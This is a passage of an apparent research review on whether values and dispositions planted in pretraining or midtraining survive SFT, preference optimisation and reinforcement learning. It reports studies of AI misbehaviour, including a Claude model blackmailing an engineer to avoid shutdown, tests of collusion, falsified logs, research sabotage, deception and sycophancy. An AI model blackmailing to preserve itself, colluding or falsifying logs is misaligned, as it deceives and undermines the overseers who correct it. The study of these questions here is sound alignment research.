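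Commercial models show a similar rise in neutral answers. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on political questions. Neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% in Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% in Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen. Gemma's score for taking a consistent stance fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but with neutral and "not sure" answers excluded, it barely changed, from 67.8% to 68.2%. So when the tuned Gemma took sides, it was about as consistent as before, although it may not have taken the same sides.

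Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. She then measured where 84 prompts fell along this direction in the base and Instruct models. The scores spanned 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the Instruct model. The base model took different sides on different prompts, writing that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model described the policy or listed arguments.

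Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan structure from the output instead of removing it, and steering along the partisan direction can still produce partisan text. Her evidence is strong that the tuned model represents partisanship, but weaker that the base model's own structure survived, because she derived the direction from the Instruct model and, as she notes, the base model's scores on it cannot be read as partisan positions. Also, a base model that argues for whichever side the prompt brings up has no single political disposition that post-training could remove.

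*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the stances of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and those in its midtraining data, and of 0.96 between the stances of the SFT model and those in the SFT data. The small difference between these correlations is compatible with the large drifts that Bhatia and colleagues found, because a correlation across policies mainly reflects which policies get more support than others. If tuning made every answer 20 points more neutral, the correlation could stay the same. The confidence interval for the base model is also wide, from 0.59 to 0.98.

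### What preference optimisation changed afterwards

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their SFT models on preference data using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that penalises movement away from the SFT model, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model. They report minimal drift with UltraFeedback, a standard set of 60,908 preference pairs. They attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually took nearly the same stance.

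"Minimal" describes the results on abortion better than those on climate change. For the smaller Llama, training on WildChat had raised neutrality on abortion by 0.73, and none of the three algorithms reversed more than 0.13 of that. On climate change, WildChat had raised neutrality by only 0.25. If the UltraFeedback figures are for the same model, as the surrounding text implies, PPO reversed 0.18 of that increase and SimPO reversed 0.24, almost all of it.

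The researchers then built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive responses were labeled as preferred, DPO raised the smaller Llama's support for abortion by 0.84. With the labels reversed, it raised opposition by 0.90. The neutrality learned from WildChat was evidently easy to undo, but the model shifted just as readily in either direction, so this was not a return to the base model's earlier stances.

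PPO barely moved the same model, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to its penalty. The learning rate may also have contributed, because DPO ran at $10^{-5}$, twenty times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ used for PPO and SimPO. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the algorithm. PPO did have large effects on models that started from Alpaca, raising opposition to immigration by 0.37. However, the appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, so this is probably evidence about only one model.

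Some evidence from Google's models supports the view that SFT matters most. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team applied Gemini's SFT mixture to a model that had only been pretrained. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution against extending this to other model families.

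Average stances can also hide large changes on individual questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from base to release and recorded the questions on which each one gave in to a user's opposing opinion. Overall, sycophancy rose in some models and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. The pattern across questions was almost entirely new in the released models. On a scale where 1 means a match with the released model's pattern, the median base model scored 0.03. SFT accounted for part of the final pattern.

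### How fast a planted value faded

WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers on contested topics, so they predictably shift a model's stances on them. A value can also fade under tuning data that has little to do with it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to show compassion for animals. They trained one copy on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, which presented attention to animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. They trained the other on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. They then put both copies through generic instruction tuning and tracked their scores on ANIMA, the animal-welfare benchmark.

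| Generic examples | Planted with documents | Planted with question-answer pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

After 2,500 examples, the gap had shrunk by 83%, and after 5,000 the remainder was no longer statistically significant. Only the first half of the decline in the last column looks like a loss of the planted compassion. The document model's score fell by 28.9 points over the first 2,500 examples but rose by 4.3 over the next 2,500, when the gap closed only because the other model's score rose by 10. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also find the late rise odd and suspect it comes from structural differences between their question-answer pairs and the generic data.

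The comparison model was also trained to be compassionate, so the gap measures the advantage of documents over question-answer pairs. The gap's disappearance doesn't mean the compassion disappeared. The urban-density model is a better control, and it still scored 10.9 points below the animal-welfare model after 5,000 unrelated examples. Retention can't be calculated because the control's score before generic tuning isn't reported. If that score was about 40%, and the animal-welfare model started near 76.8%, retention would be around 30%. That would be a serious loss, but the shrinking gap in the table would suggest that only about 1% was retained.

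A developer would normally plant a value in a base model and then train the model to be an assistant, but here the documents came after the model was already an assistant, and may have pulled it away from its usual way of answering. Generic tuning could then have restored that style along with shorter answers, which would lower a score that rewards covering many considerations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order of training is one reason their planted values faded while those of Tice and colleagues lasted. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because in a separate experiment they planted compassion in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and ordinary SFT greatly reduced the score there too.

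The document model also trained on far more text about compassion than the question-answer model, 5.12 million tokens compared with 0.19 million, because question-answer training counts only the responses, which averaged 74 tokens. Documents worked far better per example, but they may not have worked better per token, since there were 27 times as many tokens. The document model also learned more compassion, so it could lose more during instruction tuning.

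These difficulties help explain why the paper describes durability in two ways. According to the abstract, the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples and planted values may need explicit protection. But the list of contributions describes gains that "survive subsequent conventional fine-tuning", and the conclusion calls document training the more robust method. The urban-density comparison supports the claim that some of the value survives. The table offers little support for the claim of greater robustness, since the document model lost 24.6 points overall while the other model gained 11.3.

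### Speed in examples, tokens and steps

The same change can look fast or slow depending on the unit. The table converts four results using the researchers' reported batch sizes.

| Tuning run | Change | Steps | Examples | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, full tuning | Neutrality on immigration near its peak | 500 or fewer | 64,000 or fewer | 8% |
| Alpaca, full tuning | Support for immigration near its peak | 100 or fewer | 12,800 or fewer | 9% |
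| DPO on opposed pairs | Support for immigration near its peak | about 400 | about 12,800 pairs | 45% |
| Generic tuning after planting | 83% of the gap between planted models gone | about 310 | 2,500 | 50% |

DPO looks about five times slower than WildChat tuning when measured as a share of the training run, but that share depends on how long the researchers chose to train. If they had gone through WildChat once instead of three times, the same 500 steps would have been 25% of the run. Measured in examples, DPO may have been faster, since it needed 12,800 pairs and WildChat tuning needed at most 64,000 conversations.

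Step counts are not comparable either, because each step covered 128 examples in Bhatia and colleagues' SFT runs and 8 in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's. The number of examples Brazilek and Tidmarsh used is also uncertain, because their listed settings of 500 steps and a batch size of 8 give 4,000 examples, not 5,000.

Learning rate matters as well. In the small models of Luo and colleagues, behaviour shifted in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps. This product is $2 \times 10^{-5} \times 500 = 0.010$ for the first WildChat checkpoint and $5 \times 10^{-5} \times 310 \approx 0.016$ for the 2,500 generic examples. By this measure, the two runs involved similar amounts of training, although one used about 25 times as many examples. The comparison is rough because it ignores changes in learning rate during each run, and because Brazilek and Tidmarsh used LoRA, which trains a small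 correction to the weights rather than the weights themselves.

The loss of the planted value looks fastest of all when measured in tokens. Training on 2,500 generic answers removed most of a lead that had taken 5.12 million tokens to build. If those answers were about as long as the compassionate ones, they contain fewer than 0.2 million trained tokens.

These figures are all upper limits on how long the change took. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report one earlier measurement, taken after 100 steps (about 800 examples). At that point, the animal-welfare model still scored higher than the urban-density control on a test of compassion for humans. They report no ANIMA scores between 0 and 2,500 examples, the interval in which the document model lost its 28.9 points.

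## What survives a full post-training pipeline

The compassion that Brazilek and Tidmarsh planted lost most of its measured lead within 5,000 generic examples. A full post-training pipeline uses millions of examples, then preference optimisation and often reinforcement learning. Even so, Tice and colleagues found that most of their planted effect survived SFT and DPO. OpenAI then tried the same documents on a reasoning model and found little consistent effect except on questions that closely resembled them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers looked for the disposition in different places.

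### A planted disposition that lasted

Tice and colleagues gave all their 6.9-billion-parameter models the same post-training, modelled on Olmo 3's but without reinforcement learning. They ran SFT for two passes through Olmo's instruction data, about 4 billion tokens in all, and then DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents. The last column adds a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

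| Added documents about AI | Base model | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
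| Bad behaviour, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

With the system prompt, the model that had seen good behaviour throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the control, which had no added documents. On held-out questions, which had no matching documents, the figures were 7% and 31%. Measured against the control, retention on the main questions is 68% with this prompt, 61% with no system prompt, and 81% with "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the wording that the researchers used for the base models. The gap between the two models shrank mainly because the control improved, while the model that had seen good behaviour hardly changed.

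The test format may have helped preserve the gap. The test was multiple-choice, and the SFT data included multiple-choice questions from midtraining, recast as chats. The control model trained on these questions too, so they can't have created the gap. But a model that keeps training on single-letter answers might go on choosing letters the way the base model did, even as its free-form answers change.

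Format probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because the same models gave a different result on a multiple-choice personality test. The documents about good behaviour had lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on this test. Post-training removed most of the differences between models and lowered these scores in all of them.

The content of the safety data probably matters more. Most of it concerns toxic requests and dangerous information, whereas the planted documents concern deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. Tice and colleagues attribute the planted model's slight rise from 9% to 13% to this mismatch. But the mismatch also helped preserve the difference between the planted model and the control, because little in the tuning data contradicted the planted disposition or taught it to the control.

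The size of the lasting advantage also depends on comparison with a weak control. With the same system prompt, the finished OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models of about the same size, which were trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time. A better general pipeline can evidently match the model trained on those documents. The researchers also trained each version only once, so their error bars reflect variation in question wording, not variation between training runs.

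The planted disposition also did not reliably protect the models against harmful tuning data. Tice and colleagues trained four of the models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned, including the one already trained on documents about good behaviour.

### Early documents and late ones

In the base models, documents about good behaviour had the largest effect when they were added late. Half a billion tokens of them, inserted after midtraining with an equal amount of ordinary text, reduced misaligned choices to 1%. The model with about 5.5 billion such tokens spread over all of pretraining and midtraining still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. After post-training, and without a system prompt, the model with documents throughout now had the lowest rate of misaligned choices of the three, at 13%, while the midtraining-only model's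 rate had risen from 6% to 24%.

Adding documents late is still attractive for a developer with limited money, since it doesn't require a new pretraining run and the model that received documents after midtraining ended at 15%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the model with early documents also trained on eleven times as many.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, an assistant character comments on the preceding text in light of a written constitution that lists the character's values. One 3-billion-parameter model trained on the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens, and another trained on the same reflections only in the last stage. All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on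 300,000 conversations.

The early reflections improved adherence to the constitution and led to safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. The late ones did not improve choices in the dilemmas. Early reflections outperformed late ones on the dilemmas by about 4 points in a smaller model with 100 billion training tokens and by 19 points in the larger one. Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

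This is the better evidence that early training makes values last, but it comes from favourable conditions. A language model with the same constitution also wrote the SFT responses, which included reflections in the same persona. When Minder and colleagues used responses that didn't match the persona, the benefits shrank. Their experiment therefore shows that early training helps when later tuning reinforces the same character, but not that values survive unrelated tuning.

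The model trained throughout on documents about bad behaviour started out worse than the control, at 51%, but finished better, at 21% against 34%. Models given such documents late finished worse than the control, at 42% and 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, as other researchers have found for toxic text. The documents also discuss the alternative that the AI rejected, so a model could learn how the two choices differ as well as learning the bad one.

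But part of the change came before post-training. The model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, even though the share of documents about bad behaviour stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation, and with only one run, it is hard to rule out chance.

On the held-out questions, the model with bad behaviour throughout and the control both chose the misaligned action 40% of the time before post-training. After the same post-training, and with the system prompt, the rate fell to 15% for the first model and 31% for the control. Testing only the base models would have missed whatever made them respond so differently.

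### Traits that nobody planted

Models learn most things in pretraining by accident, and some of these also survive post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. If the biases came mainly from pretraining, models with the same base should resemble each other more than models tuned on the same data, and the reverse should hold if the biases came mainly from the instruction data.

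The researchers described each tuned model by its list of bias scores and measured how well the lists formed groups. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is for each model

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to models in its own group and $b$ is its average distance to models in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation. Grouping by base model gave an average of 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned showed the same pattern.

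So the base model mattered more than the instruction data, although a score of 0.104 still indicates only weak grouping. "Planted in pretraining" could also mislead, because the base models barely showed some of these biases. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability affects judgements of a valid argument, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. Tuning brought the bias out, and Itzhak and colleagues found that its direction mostly followed the base model even after they swapped the datasets. As with the documents about bad behaviour, pretraining seems to have affected how the models responded to tuning more than how they behaved before it.

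*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for values rather than cognitive biases. A reward model scores responses during reinforcement learning. Developers usually make one from an instruction-tuned language model by training it to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded their scores for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary.

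Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher than those built on Google's Gemma, which gave higher rankings to words about love and relationships. When one developer trained a Llama and a Gemma version on the same preference data, the top answers were variants of "Freedom" for Llama and of "Love" for Gemma. The researchers found the same contrast in the word probabilities of the instruction-tuned models and their base models, so it had survived both instruction tuning and preference training.

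The researchers then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 preference pairs. Reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, and a similar number did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. The researchers used LoRA, which may have limited how far the models could change.

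An inherited bias in a reward model can count twice. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The base model's leanings are already present in $P_{\text{ref}}$. If the reward model comes from the same family, they enter again through $r$. Suppose the starting model answers "freedom" twice as often as "love", and the inherited bias in the reward doubles the ratio again. The trained model will then say "freedom" four times as often.

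The results show that a trait can survive post-training without anyone having chosen it or checked for it. It's unclear which part of pretraining caused the contrast between Llama and Gemma, because the two models differ in far more than their corpora. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test closer to commercial practice. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one version on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on as many tokens about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training,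 which could have obscured the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked as expected, with the good-behaviour version scoring best and the bad-behaviour version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three versions scored much higher than the original models, which left less room for a difference.

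The order did not hold in most of the seven chat tests, which covered deception, harmful advice and compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, among other things. The versions trained on documents about good and bad AI behaviour scored about the same on five tests. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version with documents about bad behaviour did better. The version with documents about good behaviour did better, as expected, only in a blackmail scenario. Both versions matched or beat the one without documents on every chat test, so training on stories about AI misbehaviour may have made the subject more prominent for the model, however the stories ended.

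In agentic tests, where the model acts through several steps or uses tools, the averages did not differ significantly. The version with good documents did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs and worst on a test of checking long documents.

OpenAI's results are consistent with those of Tice and colleagues. Both groups found a lasting gap on the test they shared. Tice and colleagues ran no agentic tests because their models were too weak for them. The chat and agentic results concern how far the planted disposition extends. If it never extended to tool use, post-training could not have removed it there. However, OpenAI's results do undermine the inference from "the multiple-choice gap persists" to "the model is better behaved".

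### Reinforcement learning after planting

Anthropic has had better results with other documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They trained base models on generated documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained the models on a small set of ordinary chats to make them usable as assistants. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

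Kutasov and colleagues then took several versions of a smaller model, trained with and without the constitution documents, and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The rewards encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so the experiment tested whether the control without the documents would catch up, not whether reinforcement learning could remove the documents' effect. They found that the control improved, but the versions trained with the documents kept their advantage.

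It is unclear why these documents worked better than those of Tice and colleagues. These documents describe one named character in detail and give reasons for its conduct, while those of Tice and colleagues mostly describe AIs in general making a particular choice. Fiction alone does not explain the difference. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues found that stories about kind AI companions were much less effective than their scenario documents, though their model was small and the stories devoted many words to plot.

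A planted motive survived reinforcement learning less well in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, and wrote midtraining documents about dispatchers who either follow a fair-dealing charter or maximise profit. After midtraining, they applied standard instruction tuning, then trained the model on examples of the job in which both motives led to the same choice. When they tested cases where the motives conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters followed the charter in 90% of cases if it was midtrained on the charter documents, and chose profit in 92% if it was midtrained on the profit documents.

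The planted motive had therefore survived general instruction tuning and determined what the model learned from ambiguous examples. Baines and colleagues credit Li and colleagues' work on Model Spec Midtraining (2026) with first showing that midtraining can steer later tuning in this way and extend its effects to behaviour that the tuning examples don't cover.

How far the effect extends is less certain. The charter had seven clauses, and in another experiment the task examples demonstrated only five. Midtraining on all seven raised adherence to the remaining two from 19% to 53% in the large model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the midtraining documents that showed models following these two clauses. A small share of contrary examples was also enough to reverse the model's preference.

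The researchers also replaced the supervised examples of the job with reinforcement learning, using a different model, Gemma 4. They trained the base model on the charter documents and added the resulting weight changes to the public instruction-tuned version. The documents raised charter-following by 34% over the control after supervised examples, but by 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, when both the model trained on the documents and the control usually chose profit. When the model reasoned in writing, the documents' effect declined only slightly during training. It often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest ship.

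This probably happened because supervised examples and rewards constrain a model in different ways. The ambiguous rewards fit both motives equally well, and "pick the cheapest" is far easier to find by trial and error than a charter with seven clauses. The model retained its knowledge of the charter, but the charter no longer determined its choice, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would not have noticed the change.

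### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a tuned model to the behaviour it had after pretraining. If so, there is a general reason to expect the effects of pretraining to outlast those of tuning.

Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A model that gives the next token probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a lower training loss means a smaller file. Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining corpus $D_1$ and a small tuning set $D_2$ together. It saves the most space by fitting $D_1$ well. Now add a little new data, $D_3$. Under certain assumptions about the data, Ji and colleagues derive that the model's fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to its size:

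$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the divergence between the model's distribution and that of dataset $i$, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less. Tice and colleagues used 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion for SFT. By this formula, further training would disturb the fit to the SFT data about 140 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

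The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets jointly. Real training goes through them in order, which gives recent data an advantage that the formula omits. The result also implies that the fit to both older datasets gets worse, so losing the tuning faster than the pretraining does not mean that the model moves back towards pretraining.

Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on text generated by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's text always gave a lower loss than the reverse, across three models and three datasets. They read this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case), and the loss could also be lower simply because the earlier checkpoint generated more predictable text.

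In another, more persuasive experiment, the researchers tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first kind of training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The fall then slowed, as if the models had returned to their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

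But examples of unsafe answers push a model towards unsafe answers wherever it started. Distinguishing a return to pretrained behaviour from ordinary learning requires further training that favours neither safe nor unsafe answers. Tice and colleagues ran such a test by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. The misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them.

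So harmless further tuning did not return these models to their pretrained behaviour. The test was gentle, because the additional data again included the multiple-choice format. The model with good behaviour throughout could also barely show a return, since it was at 9% before post-training and 13% after. The models that post-training had moved further are more informative, and Tice and colleagues report no return for any of their pretraining mixes. Their result leaves open whether pretrained behaviour comes back quickly under hostile tuning, which Ji and colleagues tested.

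The relative amount of data cannot be the main factor. Most of the effect lasted in Tice and colleagues' study, where the planted documents and SFT data were of similar size. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model lost most of its lead even though its documents contained about 25 times as many tokens as the later tuning data.

### Where tuning does not reach

Kutasov and colleagues also write about models reverting to what they learned in pretraining. In their account, safety training changes behaviour in the situations it covers, and elsewhere the model falls back on its pretrained expectations, even though its weights haven't drifted back. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness data consisted of chats without tools. The blackmail scenario gave the model tools and a dramatic plot, and the model apparently continued it as a story about an AI.

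Results from a related scenario about sabotaging research support this account. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The weights were the same, so the difference came from how closely the situation matched the character that safety training had shaped.

Whether the post-training data bears on a trait explains several of the results better than the amount of data does. Tice and colleagues' safety data barely touched deception and power-seeking, and the planted disposition lasted in those areas. Personality differences mostly disappeared, perhaps because millions of helpful answers bear on an assistant's personality whatever their subject. Few preference pairs compare freedom with love, so training on them is unlikely to change the preference a reward model inherited.

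OpenAI's agentic results are harder to explain. With no safety training to suppress them, the planted dispositions should have affected the model's behavior, yet the versions trained on good and bad documents did not differ on average. Perhaps the documents never affected how the model uses tools, or perhaps reinforcement learning on code and mathematics replaced their effect. Testing the three versions before reinforcement learning would help distinguish these explanations, but a model straight out of midtraining can barely use tools. A short round of training on generic chat and tool-use examples, like the one Kutasov and colleagues used, would make the test possible.

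## How the content of the tuning data decides what is lost

Two tuning sets of the same size can have very different effects on a disposition. WildChat and Alpaca moved political stances differently, and the disposition that Tice and colleagues planted may have lasted because their safety data barely covered it. Experiments that start from one model with a planted disposition and change only the tuning examples test the effect of content more directly.

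### General answers and code

Seawell and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, and tuned it separately on two sets of 5,000 examples with the same settings. One set came from Dolly, a collection of general questions, summaries and creative tasks with answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The other came from Magicoder, a collection of programming tasks. They tested the resulting models on ANIMA and on MORU (Moral Reasoning under Uncertainty), which has 67 scenarios each in English, Malay and Hindi.

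They also tried reinforcement learning with GRPO on 1,500 prompts of each kind. GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of those that a reward model scores above the group's average.

| Tuning after planting | ANIMA, English | ANIMA, other languages | MORU, English | MORU, all three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 58.0% | not reported |
| SFT on Dolly | 35.7% | 22.9% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
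| SFT on Magicoder | 65.2% | 48.6% | 71.9% | 51.2% |
| GRPO, general prompts | 15.4% | not reported | not reported | 28.0% |
| GRPO, Magicoder prompts | 30.3% | not reported | not reported | 25.9% |

Tuning on Dolly lowered the English ANIMA score by 24.5 points. Tuning on Magicoder raised it by 5, which was not statistically significant. Both tuning sets were in English, but the gap between the two tuned models was almost as large in other languages, so it does not depend on the language of the examples.

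The MORU results are less consistent. The Magicoder model led by 25.5 points on the English scenarios alone, but the lead vanished over all three languages. Seawell and colleagues mostly blame Hindi, which both models wrote badly. The Magicoder model answered Hindi prompts in Hindi 60% of the time and the Dolly model only 23%, so poor Hindi lowered the Magicoder model's score more. But Hindi can't be the main reason, because the Magicoder model led by only 2.8 points on the same 67 English scenarios in the three-language run. If it had kept its 25.5-point lead on those scenarios, it would have finished about 6 points ahead overall. Until someone explains why two runs of the same questions differ so much, the evidence that Dolly damages moral reasoning in general is weak. The ANIMA gap did reappear in a second run.

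With reinforcement learning, training on code no longer preserved the planted compassion. The ANIMA score halved after training on Magicoder prompts and fell by more than half after training on general ones. The two runs used different reward models, so the prompts may not explain the difference. Both models also scored about half as much on MORU as the models tuned with SFT, which suggests that their answers had become worse in general. Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a different result with the same method and a reward model from the same developer. In their planted model, SFT on Alpaca greatly reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning did not.

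### How much of the fall is lost compassion

Dolly's answers probably caused part of the fall. Databricks warned that the collection may contain typos and factual errors, and later reviewers found cut-off instructions and poorly written answers.

Some of the tuned model's answers were strange. When a user asked whether killing 10,000 microbes was a concern for a drilling project on Jupiter's moon Europa, it replied that it was not "a space bot phycologist" and referred the question to a "bio-division". Its advice about a distressed colleague was mostly invented jargon. Seawell and colleagues present both answers as coherent English with too little moral engagement, but answers like these would fail almost any rubric.

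In a sample of 20 answers, they counted 2 as garbled. If 10% of all answers were garbled and would otherwise have scored 60%, garbling would explain only 6 of the 24.5 points. But their count is probably too low, because it accepts the two answers above as coherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports safety scores alongside accuracy and a check on the coherence of the text, and compassion scores should be reported the same way.

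Scores on ANIMA's control questions also suggest that the general quality of the model's answers changed. The score rose from 56% to 78% after tuning on Magicoder, whereas it fell to 22% after tuning on Dolly. These percentages match five, seven and two passes out of nine, so they probably come from very few answers. But if Magicoder improved the model's answers in general, some of the model's 65.2% on ANIMA reflects that improvement rather than preserved compassion.

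Seawell and colleagues had no unplanted control to separate the two, and the model they call "base" is the planted one. The nearest substitute is the plain Llama 3.1 8B that Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested on an earlier version of ANIMA. It scored 10.2% before generic tuning and 17.2% or 20.4% after. Using those scores as the control would put retention after Dolly between 31% and 37%.

Neither team tuned a plain model on code. If tuning on Magicoder would have raised the plain model's score to 35%, for example, retention after Magicoder would be about 60%, even though the planted model's score went up. The evidence that code preserves more of the value than Dolly is therefore stronger than the evidence that code preserves all of it. Seawell and colleagues also note that they tested no third subject, so they can't tell whether code is unusually harmless or Dolly unusually harmful.

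### When 2% of the examples disagree

Baines and colleagues made a much smaller change to the data in their ship-dispatch experiment. They trained their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens of charter or profit documents, then on 100 million tokens of general instructions, and finally on 8,192 examples of the job. In the main run, every example fitted both motives. In other runs, they replaced 164 examples (2%) with cases in which the motives conflicted and the answer favoured one of them.

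They then tested each model on new conflicts. The table gives the percentage of charter choices, then the percentage of profit choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose something else or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
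| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The 164 examples favouring profit cut the share of choices that followed the charter from 90% to 13%. Answers in the usual format are a single line naming a choice, so all 164 total between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. Increasing midtraining to a billion tokens about the charter hardly helped, as the model still followed it in only 17% of cases.

The model was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished between them favoured profit. The number of examples in a tuning set is therefore a poor measure of how strongly it affects a particular value. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter and another 10% favoured profit, which weakened both planted motives.

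In the reverse case, examples favouring the charter cut profit choices from 92% to 46% in the planted model, which had trained on profit documents, and from 55% to 9% in the control. The gap between the two models was 37 points both before and after, so by the retention measure the planted model lost nothing.

The charter model's lead over its control shrank from 53 points to 8. The gap between two scores near zero can only be small, but the charter model's ratio of charter to profit choices also fell, from 19 times the control's ratio to 3 times.

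The evidence is too weak to conclude that profit motives are more durable than principled ones. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the profit motive's lead shrank from 37 points to 6. Baines and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions, so GLM's result may be due to chance.

The results from before the job examples also qualify the claim that the charter motive survived general instruction tuning. The charter model made 33% charter choices and 14% profit choices, compared with 16% and 7% for the control. The ratio was about the same in both models, and many answers were unusable, so the charter documents had not yet produced a clear preference for the charter over profit. The documents did have some effect, because the two models learned very different things from the same ambiguous examples.

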